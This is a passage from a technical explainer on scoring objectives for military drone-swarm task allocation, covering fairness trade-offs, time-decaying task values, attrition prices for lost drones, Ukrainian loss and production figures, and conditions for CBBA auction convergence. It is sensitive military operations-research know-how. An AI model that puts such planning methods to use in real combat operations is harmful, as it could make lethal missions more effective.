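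This omission matters because their drones all start from one depot and return to it. Joining two round trips into one replaces a flight back to the depot and out again with a direct flight, which is never longer. Without a range limit, one drone can therefore always visit everything with no more total travel than a swarm. Their search method may still produce balanced plans, but the formula doesn't score plans any better for being balanced.

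### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, treat efficiency and fairness as the two key issues in designing an objective for sharing out resources. In 2011 they had introduced a measure of the conflict between them. The price of fairness, as *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) defines it, is the relative loss of efficiency in a fair solution compared with the solution that has the highest total utility:

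price of fairness = (S − F) / S.

S is the highest possible total, and F is the total under the fair solution. The 2011 paper covers two kinds of fairness. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Proportional fairness allows a change only if the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses.

Suppose three staff sections each depend on a different kind of task in the river scenario: the radar site, the crossings or the villages. With two drones and the swing-weighting scores of 100, 30 and 10, the no-villages plan scores highest, at 160, but the section that needs the villages gets nothing. Only the mixed plan gives every section something, so it is the max-min fair choice. It scores 140, which is 20 below the highest total, so the price of fairness is 20/160, or 12.5%.

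Under the original scores of 5, 3 and 2, the highest total is 12 and the mixed plan scores 10, so the price of fairness is 16.7%. The drones fly the same mixed plan in both cases. Staff who report a price of fairness should also report the weights, because a weighting error changes the price too.

### Equal work and equal service

A fairness term also has to specify who should be treated fairly. Dias and colleagues point out that robots don't care whether the outcome is "fair". Equal workload among drones therefore needs a practical reason, such as even battery wear, an earlier finish or manageable shifts for the operators. People waiting at the targets do care, but balancing the drones' paths may not help them.

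**Example – Equal flights and unequal waits**

Two drones each fly for 10 minutes. The northern drone reaches its four villages at minutes 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the southern drone reaches its four at minutes 7, 8, 9 and 10. The workload penalty is 0, but the average wait is 4 minutes in the north and 8.5 in the south.

If the commander wants equal service, the objective has to be based on arrival times at the targets. One option is to minimise the longest wait, but this can make the average wait much longer. In the lone-target example, the drone would go to the lone target first, which cuts the longest wait from 11 minutes to 10 but raises the average from 5.75 to 8.25. Penalising the difference in waits between north and south has the same fault as the workload penalty, because the software could reduce the difference by making the north wait longer.

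A limit on each target's wait is often easier to explain. The commander might accept any plan in which no village waits more than 12 minutes, and the software can then choose the one with the shortest average wait. In the lone-target example, that limit allows the drone to visit the group first.

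## Scoring urgency, deadlines and lost opportunities

A 12-minute limit for every village makes sense only if they can all wait equally long, and targets often differ in how long they can wait. A bridge will still be there in an hour, but a truck parked beside it may not be. The objective function therefore needs two numbers for each task: its importance, which is its value if a drone does it immediately, and its urgency, which is how fast that value falls.

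Orders often mix importance with urgency. "Check the truck first" may mean that the truck matters more than the bridge, or only that it will leave sooner. If the truck is only more urgent but the engineer gives it a higher weight, it keeps that weight long after it has probably driven off.

### Standard forms

In the table, R is the task's base value, t the arrival time in minutes, E the start of a time window and D the deadline.

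| Form | Score on arrival at t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard time window | R if E ≤ t ≤ D, otherwise 0 | A convoy that will cross a bridge between two known times |
| Lateness penalty | R − p × max(0, t − D) | A report that holds up the staff for every minute it is late |
| Step | R up to D, then a smaller value | Pictures of a crossing, which help the assault first and the repair crews later |
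| Exponential decay | R × λᵗ | The last known position of a vehicle that may move at any time |

The discount factor λ is the share of its value that a task keeps each minute. Exponential decay makes sense for targets that may leave. If a truck has a 10% chance of driving off in any minute, the chance that it is still there after t minutes is 0.9ᵗ, so the expected value of going to look is R × 0.9ᵗ.

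The wrong scoring method can defeat the mission's purpose. According to *A Decentralized Multi-UAV Spatio-Temporal Multi-Task Allocation Approach for Perimeter Defense* (2021), a penalty for delay doesn't suit guarding a perimeter, because a late interception means the defence has already failed. With a penalty, the software could accept one breach in exchange for doing several other tasks promptly.

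### When the less valuable task goes first

Suppose task X is worth 10 and loses 1% of its remaining value each minute, while task Y is worth 6 and loses 10%. The tasks are 10 minutes' flight apart, and one drone is equally far from both.

| Distance to both | Order | Score from X | Score from Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Y first | 8.2 | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| 10 minutes | X first | 9.0 | 0.7 | 9.8 |
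| 40 minutes | Y first | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 40 minutes | X first | 6.7 | 0.03 | 6.7 |

The order depends on how much value each task would lose by going second. When both are 10 minutes away, Y would lose 1.36 and X only 0.86, so the drone is right to visit Y first even though Y is less valuable. When both are 40 minutes away, Y would lose only 0.06 because little of its value remains, while X would lose 0.64, so X should go first. The order reverses at a distance of about 15 minutes.

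Sorting the tasks by value alone would get the near case wrong, and sorting them by urgency alone would get the far case wrong.

### Tasks that are already late

A decaying score therefore makes the software drop urgent tasks once they are late. In the far case, the drone still visits Y second, but only because no other task is available. Any other task worth more than 0.03 could replace Y.

That is sensible if Y is a truck that has probably gone, but wrong if Y is a village where people will still need help after a delay. The score should measure what a visit at time t would still achieve, and the engineer has to ask the commander about late visits separately from early ones.

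One remedy is a floor F, below which the value never falls:

s(t) = F + (R − F) × λᵗ.

**Example – A floor sends the urgent task to second place**

Both tasks are 10 minutes away, and the drone visits Y first until the engineer gives Y a floor of 3. With the floor, waiting lowers Y's score by only 0.68, compared with 0.86 for X. Visiting X first now scores 12.4 and visiting Y first scores 12.2, so the drone visits X first.

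A floor keeps a late task in the plan but reduces the penalty for delaying it. If the commander wants Y done early as well, the engineer has to add a deadline.

With a lateness penalty, finishing a late task sooner always gives a higher score, because each further minute subtracts the same amount. But the score can fall below zero. A task worth 6 with a penalty of 0.5 per minute reaches zero 12 minutes after its deadline, and software that is allowed to leave tasks undone will drop it after that. To prevent this, the engineer can also apply the penalty to undone tasks, as if each were late until the end of the mission.

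A constraint can require a drone to visit Y by a set time, but the engineer also needs a rule for what happens if no drone can get there in time.

Liu and Zhang's delivery drones give up a task when they calculate that they will miss its deadline, so that another drone can claim it. Liu and Zhang also tested two ways to protect tasks before the deadline. The first strengthened a drone's claim to a task as the spare time ran out, and had no measurable effect on the share of tasks completed. The second flagged unattended tasks close to their deadlines and raised that share by 2.2 percentage points.

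The flag worked mainly because it lifted a distance penalty that otherwise keeps each drone near its starting point. It worked only while it was selective. When Liu and Zhang raised the threshold from 700 to 1,500 seconds before the deadline, completion fell from about 80% to 74%. All the initial tasks had deadlines within the first 1,200 seconds, so the higher threshold treated them all as emergencies from the start.

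### Setting the decay rate

Few commanders could say whether a task should keep 95% or 97% of its value each minute. Most could say when half the value would be gone. If the answer is h minutes, then

λ = 0.5^(1/h).

A task that loses half its value in 15 minutes has a factor of 0.955 per minute. Task Y's factor of 0.90 halves its value in 6.6 minutes, and task X's factor of 0.99 halves its value in 69 minutes. The time unit also matters, because a factor of 0.95 halves the value in 13.5 minutes if the software counts in minutes, but in 13.5 seconds if it counts in seconds.

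Asking a commander when a task will have lost three-quarters of its value tests whether exponential decay is the right form. If the task loses half its value in 15 minutes, under exponential decay it should lose three-quarters in 30. A commander who answers 17 minutes is describing something close to a deadline, and one who answers two hours probably wants a floor below which the value doesn't fall.

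**Example – Decay removes the radar site from the plan**

In the river scenario with two drones, the plan includes the radar site under the swing-weighting scores of 100, 30 and 10. The commander now says that the radar moves often, so examining it loses half its value after 30 minutes. The crossings and villages keep their value.

The drone finishes at the radar site at minute 60, when the task is worth 25. This lowers the no-villages plan's score from 160 to 85, so the no-radar plan now scores higher, at 90. The radar site stays in the plan only if its value takes more than about 35 minutes to halve.

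The result also depends on when the software credits the score. If the drone reaches the site at minute 20 and starts sending live pictures, the engineer could credit the task on arrival. The task would then be worth 63, and the plan would include the site again.

### Time windows in optimisers and auctions

An optimiser handles time windows by adding a variable aⱼ for the arrival time at each task. If the task takes dⱼ minutes and the flight from task j to task k takes τⱼₖ, the constraints are

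Eⱼ ≤ aⱼ ≤ Dⱼ − dⱼ

aₖ ≥ aⱼ + dⱼ + τⱼₖ if the same drone does k straight after j.

The first line requires the drone to arrive early enough to finish the task. Not every method requires this. Ponda, Redding and colleagues extended CBBA to tasks with time windows in *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints*, but Godoy and Gini, in *Task allocation for spatially and temporally distributed tasks*, say this extension checks only that the vehicle arrives before the deadline. Under that rule, a drone could start a 20-minute search one minute before the window closes.

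Auctions are harder to run when tasks have overlapping time windows. If no two windows overlap, the tasks can only be done in one order, and a drone only has to check that it can fly from one to the next in time. Godoy and Gini explain that some earlier auctions barred overlaps because they relied on this strict order. With overlaps, a drone may have to insert a new task ahead of those it has already won, which delays them.

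**Example – One insertion delays two tasks**

A drone plans to start a 10-minute task at minute 10, in a window that closes at minute 40. Doing a new task first would delay that start to minute 20. The planned task would still end at minute 30, within its window. But the drone must also start a third task, five minutes' flight away, by minute 30. It would arrive at minute 35, so it can't do the new task first.

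Godoy and Gini added such a check to CBBA, along with a score that depends on when each task's time window closes. With ten agents and 100 tasks spread over a large area, their version completed 34% to 50% more tasks than the original, depending on how long the tasks took. When all 100 tasks became available at once, it completed an average of 31.5, compared with 12.9 for the original.

The original implementation ignored closing times in its scores, which made it a weak baseline, but it still did better on some short tasks. With three agents, 20 tasks and windows four times as long as the task, it completed 18.4 of the shortest tasks, against 15.7 for the new version. It completed 7.2 of the longest tasks, against 12.9 for the new version. Engineers should therefore test a time-window extension on tasks of realistic length.

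More recent work also allows for uncertain flight times. In *Dynamic Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Uncertainty and Communication Constraints*, Mendoza, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated delivery drones over about 150 square kilometres of San Francisco and scored each delivery by the probability that the drone would arrive before the window closed. This turns a hard deadline into a score that falls gradually as time runs out. Each drone picks the task whose score it would raise the most. If one drone has a 60% chance of delivering a package, sending a second with the same chance adds only 24 percentage points.

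The study compared this rule with three others, including one that always serves the nearest deadline. Over 100 trials per setting, with 15 drones at five depots, this rule left the fewest packages late when windows were nominally 15 or 30 minutes long. At 45 minutes, it did about as well as a tree-search method that needed far more computing time. Serving the nearest deadline did worse because it ranks packages only by urgency, so it can send a drone to a package that will probably be delivered too late.

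All the packages in this test counted equally. An engineer could multiply each probability by the task's weight, but Mendoza and colleagues leave tasks of different value to later work, so their results don't cover a commander's priorities.

### Tasks that arrive during the mission

A plan can be optimal for the known tasks but leave no drone free for the next one. According to *Exhaustive-Serve-Longest Control for Multi-robot Scheduling Systems* (2025), teams often handle new arrivals by re-running the optimisation. Re-running it doesn't help if every drone is already committed.

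**Example – Holding the third drone**

All three drones in the river scenario are ready, and the commander needs results by minute 60. A new sighting worth 100 points may come in by minute 20 and would take 40 minutes to investigate. Once launched, a drone can't change its tasks.

Sending the third drone to the villages immediately scores 30. If it waits until minute 20 and there is no sighting, it can still check two villages, which scores 20. If the probability of a sighting is q, waiting has an expected score of 100q + 20(1 − q), which exceeds 30 when q is greater than 1/8.

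If the drone could divert after its first village, it should leave at once, because it could still reach the sighting. So the case for a reserve depends on how easily drones can be diverted from their tasks. Mendoza and colleagues' drones must finish an attempt and return to the depot before they can start another.

The estimate of q is the weak point. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that plans for predicted requests and adjusts their weight based on how reliable the predictions prove to be.

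When a new task arrives, the team must decide how much of the old plan to reopen. If the drone assigned to the villages has no spare minutes, it can't accept a 20-minute task worth 50 unless it releases a village worth 10. In *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, Buckman, How and Choi compared releasing no tasks, all tasks or only those with the lowest bids. They simulated eight drones with 80 tasks, using exponential decay, and added eight new tasks one at a time.

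Releasing everything took the most rounds of messages. Releasing the 24 lowest bids took fewer rounds on average, and the scores were better than with none released and generally closer to those of a full replan. Every task started with the same value, so the test didn't measure how well the method handles a new task that outranks all the others. Buckman and colleagues suggest releasing more tasks in that case.

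### The cost of replanning too often

Drones' bids change as they move, so a team that keeps reopening the auction may keep swapping tasks. Liu and Zhang ran CBBA continuously with ten drones and 30 tasks. Tasks changed hands a median of 660 times per mission, compared with 19 under their own method. CBBA's count is partly inflated because a drone that loses one task also releases those it added later, but its drones still flew 55 km in wasted trips, compared with 45 km under Liu and Zhang's method. When the simulation randomly dropped 10% of radio messages, CBBA's median fell to 113 transfers and it completed slightly more tasks, because the lost messages interrupted the swapping.

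Their remedy is to lock a task to a drone that is working on it or is within a short distance of it (50 metres, for example), whatever the other drones bid. Adding the lock roughly halved the messages per completed task and raised completion by 1.2 percentage points. With the full method, adding up to ten tasks during the mission lowered completion of the original tasks by only 1.8 points.

Another way to replan less often is to release new tasks to the allocator in batches. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, tested this with four simulated robots, 50 tasks and four allocation methods. Batching reduced both the number of allocator runs and the total computing time in 31 of 48 comparisons, but increased both in 11.

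Batching added the most delay when tasks arrived slowly. When one task arrived every 13 seconds, the first task in a batch of four waited for three more arrivals, the second for two and the third for one, so the average wait across the four was about 20 seconds. The measured delay before a robot reached a new task grew by 20 to 24 seconds. Under one of the methods, it rose from 14 seconds to 34, but limiting each task's wait for its batch to 10 seconds reduced it to 21.

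On a very small processor, batching sometimes also made the robots faster. In four missions with the same allocation method, it cut the average delay from 62 seconds to 38, because the processor had been spending so long replanning. Lott and Honary chose this case to illustrate the effect, and other methods and arrival rates gave different results.

Whether a team should wait for a batch depends on how quickly the tasks lose value. A task like Y, which loses half its value in 6.6 minutes, loses about 3% during a 20-second wait. If the value halved every minute, the same wait would reduce it by 21%.

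## Pricing the loss of a drone

The scores so far assume that every drone survives its mission. Over defended ground some will be lost, and a drone that goes down early leaves its remaining tasks undone. Software can reassign those tasks afterwards. In a simulation in *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025), one drone goes down after 50 seconds and the software passes its two unfinished tasks to another. But this replanning doesn't keep the first drone out of danger. The objective function needs the probability of a loss and an attrition price, which is the score deducted for a loss, to do that.

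### Adding expected loss to the score

If Pᵢ is the probability that drone i survives its plan and cᵢ is its attrition price, the software has to

maximise (expected total of the task scores) − Σᵢ cᵢ (1 − Pᵢ).

Suppose a drone can do safe tasks worth 6 in total and a risky task worth 6. It has a 60% chance of surviving and completing the risky one.

| Plan | Expected score | With an attrition price of c |
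|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks only | 6 | 6 |
| Risky task first | 7.2 | 7.2 − 0.4c |
| Safe tasks first | 9.6 | 9.6 − 0.4c |

The risky task adds an expected value of 3.6 whether the drone does it first or last. If the drone does it first, it has only a 60% chance of reaching the safe tasks, so their expected value is also 3.6. If it does the safe tasks first, they add the full 6. The attrition price doesn't affect the order, because the drone runs the same risk either way. Urgency can change the order. The risky task should go first if it would lose more than two-thirds of its value while waiting.

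With no attrition price, the software always adds the risky task, and would do so even if the drone had a 1% chance of survival, for a gain of 0.06. With an attrition price of c, the gain is 3.6 − 0.4c, so the software leaves the task out when c is above 9.

The break-even price of losing a drone is sp / (1 − p), where s is the task's worth and p is the drone's probability of survival. For a task worth 6, the price rises from 4 at 40% survival to 9 at 60% and 24 at 80%. In this example, an error of 20 percentage points in the survival estimate therefore matters more than halving or doubling the price.

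These figures assume that the drone radios its results as it goes. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024) mentions a foraging problem in which a robot that doesn't get back loses everything it has collected. If the drone in the example has to carry its pictures home, both orders score 0.6 × 12 = 7.2. The risky task then adds only 1.2 to the 6 points from the safe tasks, and the break-even price falls from 9 to 3.

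**Example – The price of keeping the radar site**

In the river scenario with two drones and swing-weighting scores of 100, 30 and 10, the radar site now carries the same 40% risk, and the other tasks are safe. The no-villages plan scores 60 for the site and 60 for the crossings, minus 0.4c, where c is the attrition price. The no-radar plan scores 90. If c is above 75, the no-radar plan scores higher, so the software drops the radar site, which is the commander's first priority.

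### Survival along a route

A route usually has several dangerous stretches. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

A drone that flies ten stretches with a 90% chance of surviving each has about a 35% chance of surviving them all, whereas adding the ten 10% risks would wrongly predict a certain loss. Software that can only add costs can use −ln pⱼ as the cost of stretch j, where pⱼ is the chance of surviving it, because the route with the lowest sum has the highest product of survival probabilities.

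*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a grid map in which each cell has its own probability of bringing a drone down. The drones have to survey the whole map from nine waypoints. They can't use radio, so data counts only if a drone brings it back to base. The table compares the paper's three strategies for three drones. The last column is calculated from the survival probabilities the paper gives for each route.

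| Strategy | Probability of a complete survey | Expected drones lost |
|---|---|---|
| Split the waypoints between the drones | 0.684 | 0.33 |
| Send every drone to every waypoint | 0.976 | 0.87 |
| Split the waypoints, then send survivors along the failed routes | 0.980 | 0.43 |

Sending every drone to every waypoint raises the probability of success by 0.29 compared with splitting the waypoints among the drones, but loses 0.54 more drones on average. This is worthwhile if the loss of a drone is priced at less than 54% of the mission's value.

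Gaiewski and colleagues also set a target of 99%, which requires a fourth drone under the second strategy. The fourth drone adds 0.017 to the probability of success and 0.29 to the expected number of drones lost, so it is worth adding only if the value assigned to a drone is below about 6% of the mission's value. A commander who asks for 99% accepts this trade-off, probably without realizing it.

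The third strategy does best, but it assumes that survivors can relaunch without delay and that the enemy doesn't reinforce a route where it has already brought down a drone. The second strategy depends on losses being independent, which is doubtful here because two of the three routes follow the same loop in opposite directions. If an unmapped threat on the loop stopped every drone that passed, a second drone on that loop would add nothing.

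Randomly changing each cell's risk by up to 2 percentage points raised the number of drones needed for 99% from four to five or six. The test itself caused part of this increase. It kept every cell's risk at or above 0.1%, so the changes made the safest cells more dangerous on average.

### Capping the risk

The commander can limit the probability of losing a drone instead of pricing the loss. Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem*, maximise the expected number of sites a team visits while requiring each robot to survive with at least a set probability. Their method picks paths greedily. If it can find the best path for each robot, the result is guaranteed to be at least 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%, of the best possible when the required survival probability is 90%, and at least 45% when it is 60%.

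A cap on risk ignores what the task is worth. In the first example, a minimum survival probability of 70% would rule out the risky task even if it were worth 600. A minimum of 50%, with no attrition price, would let the software add the task for a gain of only 0.1. An engineer can use both, setting the cap to exclude risks that no result would justify and using the price to choose among the remaining plans.

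The engineer also has to decide whether the cap on risk applies to each drone or to the whole team. If ten drones each run an independent 10% risk of loss, the chance of losing at least one is 65%.

Stagg and Peterson (2025), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs in Contested Environments*, cap the risk for one high-priority drone and treat the others as expendable scouts. The scouts locate enemy radars by picking up their signals, and the high-priority drone leaves once the software has found it a safe path. At every point checked on that path, the probability of detection must be no more than 15%, with 90% confidence. The scouts' objective function is a weighted sum that rewards finding new radars, locating known ones more precisely and searching towards the high-priority drone's destination, but it has no term for the loss of a scout.

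In 50 simulated layouts of 13 radars, the scouts found a path in 94% of runs, compared with 86% when they swept the area in strips. The difference was four runs, and Stagg and Peterson had chosen the best weights on the same 50 layouts. With 20 scouts, the team found a path every time. The true probability of detection exceeded 15% on three of those 50 paths, fewer than the 90% confidence level would suggest.

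Because the cap applies to each point separately, it doesn't limit the risk over the whole flight. A drone that faces ten independent 15% chances of detection has about an 80% chance of being seen at least once.

### Average results and worst cases

An expected score counts a 40% chance of losing a drone as 0.4 of a loss. Over many separate flights, the average loss per flight is close to that. On a single flight, though, the team loses a whole drone or none, and a commander with only one drone may care more about losing it than about the average.

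In the first example, adding the risky task gives 12 points with probability 0.6 and 6 − c points with probability 0.4.

| What the software maximises | Refuses the risky task at a price above |
|---|---|
| Expected score | 9 |
| Average of the worst half of outcomes | 1.5 |
| Worst outcome | 0 |

The middle rule is a form of conditional value at risk. The worst half of cases is made up of the 40% in which the drone goes down and another 10% in which it returns. The average score across that half is 7.2 − 0.8c, compared with 6 for the safe tasks alone. A cautious commander can therefore refuse a task that would raise the expected score, even at the same attrition price. The engineer should ask about the price and the caution separately, because raising the price to allow for caution and then using a worst-case rule counts the caution twice.

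A worst-case rule can also apply across drones. Gaiewski and colleagues split the waypoints to maximise the lowest survival probability in the team while balancing the distances flown. One waypoint is so dangerous that no drone has much more than a 73% chance of visiting it and returning. The drone sent there sets the minimum, so reducing the risk to the others does not raise it, much as shortening the shorter paths does not improve the result in min-max routing.

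Expected losses also don't show whether drones share a danger. If ten drones each have an independent 40% chance of being lost, the team loses four on average. The average is still four if one hidden missile battery would hit either all ten or none, but the commander then has a 40% chance of losing the whole team.

### What the price should cover

The purchase cost belongs in the price because the money could have bought something else. The rest depends on what the drone was doing and what would happen without it:

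- **Lost work.** This is the score the drone would have earned before a replacement arrived. A long replacement time raises it, so charging for the delay separately would count it twice.
- **Exposed information.** Gaiewski and colleagues warn that a captured drone could reveal its data, its mission and the parameters of any machine-learning model on board. The engineer multiplies this harm by the chance that the enemy recovers the drone.
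- **Danger to people.** A patrol may rely on the drone to warn of an ambush. If no gain would justify leaving the patrol uncovered, a constraint should keep a drone overhead.

Each part has to be in the same points as the task scores. The commander can supply these values by answering tradeoff questions like those used for the weights.

**Example – Ten cheap drones and no delivery for three days**

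A team has ten drones, and replacements arrive after the third day. Each day, every drone can do safe tasks worth 6 and then a new risky task worth 6. A drone has a 60% chance of surviving each risky task. The drones cost so little that the engineer sets the attrition price to 0.

The software adds the risky task every day. On average, 6 drones remain after the first day, 3.6 after the second and about 2 after the third. The expected total is 188 points.

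If the drones do only the safe tasks for two days and add the risky one on the third, the expected total is 216, and six drones remain. A drone that survives the second day can earn 9.6 on the third, so losing it on the second day forfeits 9.6, just above the break-even price of 9. Losing it on the first day forfeits 15.6. No work follows the third day, so the right price for a loss that day is 0.

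Drones in Ukraine have been both cheap and scarce. In 2024 the government contracted to buy 1.6 million drones for 114 billion hryvnias, according to *Game of drones* (2025) by OSW, a Warsaw research centre. That is about $1,700 each at the exchange rate OSW uses for 2025. But OSW reports estimates that a brigade used several hundred first-person-view (FPV) drones a month and needed about 2,500.

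Production has grown since. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reports production of 4 million aerial drones in 2025 and a target of 7 million for 2026. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts capacity for FPV drones alone at more than 8 million a year. National totals don't show how many drones a particular unit will receive this week, so the staff need the unit's own delivery dates to set a price. Supplies can also depend on other countries. OSW found that about 90% of the fibre-optic thread available for cable-guided drones came from China.

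The example's 60% survival rate is low but realistic. The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023) cites estimates by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that a quadcopter lasted three flights on average and a fixed-wing drone six. If every flight carries the same risk, these averages correspond to survival rates of 67% and 83% per flight, and a 60% rate corresponds to an average of 2.5 flights.

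Those estimates describe the early part of the war and average very different flights together. According to Aviation Week's *Ukrainian Conflict Holds Lessons On Dispersal, Munitions*, skilled crews who programmed routes behind terrain could make their drones last longer. If an engineer applies the average rate to every route, the software can't take into account that some routes are safer than others.

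More recent counts are harder to use. UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) reports a Ukrainian claim of about 195,000 fixed-wing and 66,000 multirotor drones destroyed since January. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and it can't be converted to a loss rate without the number of flights. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives a rate for Russia's long-range attacks: Ukraine's defences stopped 81% of the drones in December 2025. But most of these drones fly one way, so their loss is certain. The software should therefore deduct their full price at launch and use the interception rate only to reduce the task score.

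### What "attritable" means

Militaries call a drone attritable if they can accept its loss. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems Conceptualization and Key Players* (2024), from the U.S. defence information centre DSIAC, describes a spectrum from expendable systems, which a force intends to lose, to crewed aircraft, which it plans to recover. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes a U.S. definition of attritable aircraft as routinely reusable but affordable enough for a commander to put at risk.

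According to the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. Air Force suggested a cost range of $2 million to $20 million per aircraft in 2020, while the Army requested about $501,000 each for systems it called "attritable or optionally recoverable". The House of Representatives passed a limit of $10 million for one class of attritable aircraft, but the final law left it out.

The Royal Air Force sorts drones into three tiers. Its *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* expects disposable drones to fly one or very few missions. Attritable drones are expected to survive, though losses are acceptable. Losing a survivable drone would significantly affect how the force fights. The strategy values a drone by both its financial cost and its "exploitation cost", which together come closer to an attrition price than financial cost alone. In UK Defence Journal's *UK outlines three tiers of military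 drones*, an official says disposable drones cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. A disposable British drone can therefore cost about as much as an attritable U.S. Army drone.

Small Wars Journal's *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026) proposes defining attritability by how fast industry can replace losses. In its example, losing 10,000 attack drones a month at $35,000 each would cost $350 million in production, before storage, transport and software. The essay sorts systems into seven levels of tolerance for loss, using weighted criteria such as supply chains and the risk of capture. A drone labelled "attritable" on its data sheet can still have an attrition price above 0. The essay's levels can help a buyer, but an allocator also needs to know how many drones are left and when more will arrive.

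### Do cheap drones encourage more risk?

An essay in Small Wars Journal also argues that disposable drones may lower the threshold for using force. If no one on their own side dies, leaders may find losses politically tolerable and commit drones more readily, and operators may care less about losing them. The essay offers no data on past decisions to use force to support this.

The evidence is firmer that low cost leads forces to accept more risk to the vehicles themselves, because some do so as policy. The Royal Air Force lists lower cost among the reasons its drones could fly in more dangerous areas. It would answer the objection by saying that drones are meant to take such risks, since the alternative may be to send aircrew. Ukraine's experience doesn't settle the question of escalation, because OSW links the growth of drone use there to shortages of artillery shells and soldiers in a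 war already under way.

A higher attrition price would make the software assign fewer flights that risk losing a drone, but it's a poor safeguard against escalation. The software deducts the price only for expected losses, so a safe flight across a border would incur almost no deduction, however much it alarmed the other side. A commander who wants to prevent such flights has to make the border a constraint.

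## Writing scores that a distributed auction can use

A central optimiser can maximise almost any total, including one with decaying scores and penalties for losing drones. A distributed auction works with fewer scoring formulas, because each drone bids with incomplete information and the team settles conflicts by comparing bids. Under some formulas, drones that use CBBA never agree on an allocation.

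### How CBBA works

CBBA alternates between two phases. In the first, each drone builds a bundle, which is a list of tasks in the order it added them:

1. The drone clears its old bundle, because new messages may have changed what it can win.
2. It computes its marginal gain for each task, trying the task at every position in its planned route.
3. It rules out any task for which it can't beat the highest bid it knows of.
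4. It adds the task with the highest remaining gain and bids that amount.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the bundle is full or no task would add to its score.

In the second phase, each drone tells its neighbours the highest bid it knows for each task and which drone made it. The higher bid wins, and a tie goes to the drone with the lower number. A drone that loses a task also releases every task it added afterwards because, as *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) explains, the values of those later tasks depended on the earlier part of the bundle. The drones then rebuild their bundles, and stop when no bid has changed for a set number of rounds.

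**Example – Two drones bid for the river tasks**

With scores of 100, 30 and 10, both drones bid 100 for the radar site and have no time left for anything else. The tie goes to drone 1. Drone 2 releases the site and builds a new bundle from the two crossings, bidding 30 for each. The bids no longer conflict, so the team settles on the no-villages plan, which has the highest possible total of 160.

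### The diminishing-marginal-gain condition

Let gᵢⱼ(b) be drone i's marginal gain from adding task j to bundle b, and let b ⊕ k be the same bundle with task k added at the end. CBBA's guarantees require that

gᵢⱼ(b) ≥ gᵢⱼ(b ⊕ k) for every drone i, every bundle b and any two other tasks j and k.

Taking one task must never make another worth more. *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2012) describes this condition as a special case of submodularity, a mathematical property that rules out such increases for any set of assignments.

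The fixed scores in the river scenario meet the condition because a task adds its full score until the drone has too little time for it, and then adds nothing.

The time-discounted score, R × λᵗ, also meets this condition if new tasks can't delay those already in the plan. A detour to one task never brings a drone to another sooner, so the arrival time t can't decrease and the score can't rise. If new tasks can delay planned ones, a drone's bid for a task can rise as its plan grows. Turner, Meng and colleagues (2018) use the no-delay rule in *Fast Consensus for Fully Distributed Multi-Agent Task Allocation*.

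**Example – An insertion makes the next bid rise**

Each task loses half its value every 10 minutes. Task A, worth 160, is a 20-minute flight to the west. Tasks B and C, worth 70 each, are together, a 10-minute flight to the east. The drone adds A first, for a gain of 40.

If the drone is allowed to delay A, the best place for B is before A. B then scores 35, but A's score falls from 40 to 10, so adding B gains only 5. Adding C at the same place causes no further delay, so C's gain is now 35, up from 5 before the drone added B.

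If the drone is not allowed to delay A, it has to visit B and C afterwards, when each scores about 2. The condition now holds, but the total is about 44, compared with 80 for going east first.

### What the guarantees cover

Choi and colleagues proved that if the scores meet the condition, the drones need at most D × N rounds to reach a conflict-free allocation, where N is the number of assignments and D is the network diameter, the number of radio hops between the two drones furthest apart. Four drones in a chain have a diameter of 3, so they need at most 18 rounds to assign six tasks.

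Their proof of the other guarantee, at least half the best possible total, assumes that the drones' information is accurate.

**Example – Half the best total without the first priority**

A drone's score for a task is the task's weight minus its distance from the drone in kilometres, and each drone has time for one task. Drone 1 can watch a crossing that has a weight of 50 and is 10 km away, for a score of 40. It could instead examine the radar site, which has a weight of 100 but is 61 km away, for a score of 39. Drone 2 has no sensor for the radar site and can only watch the crossing, for a score of 39.

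Drone 1 wins the crossing with its bid of 40, and drone 2 gets nothing. Sending drone 1 to the site and drone 2 to the crossing would have scored 78.

The auction's total is 51% of the best, so it satisfies the 50% guarantee even though no drone examines the site. The guarantee covers only the total score and doesn't ensure that any particular task gets done. In the river scenario with two drones, half the best total is 80, so the no-radar plan, which scores 90, also satisfies it. A commander who insists on having the site examined needs to assign that task first and then auction the rest.

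The proof also allows for a limit on how many tasks each drone can take, but not on how many minutes it can fly. Suppose a drone has 60 minutes, which it can spend on one task worth 5 or on twelve five-minute tasks worth 4 each. It bids for the task worth 5 first and has no time for the others, which would have scored 48. The guarantee of one-half therefore doesn't cover teams with limited flying time, although such teams can still reach agreement.

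### How subtracting distance breaks the condition

Suppose a drone scores each task as 50 minus the extra kilometres it must fly. One task is 10 km from the drone. Another is 12 km away, but only 2 km from the first. The drone bids 40 for the first task. The second would score 38 by itself, but it scores 48 once the first is in the drone's plan, because it then adds only 2 km.

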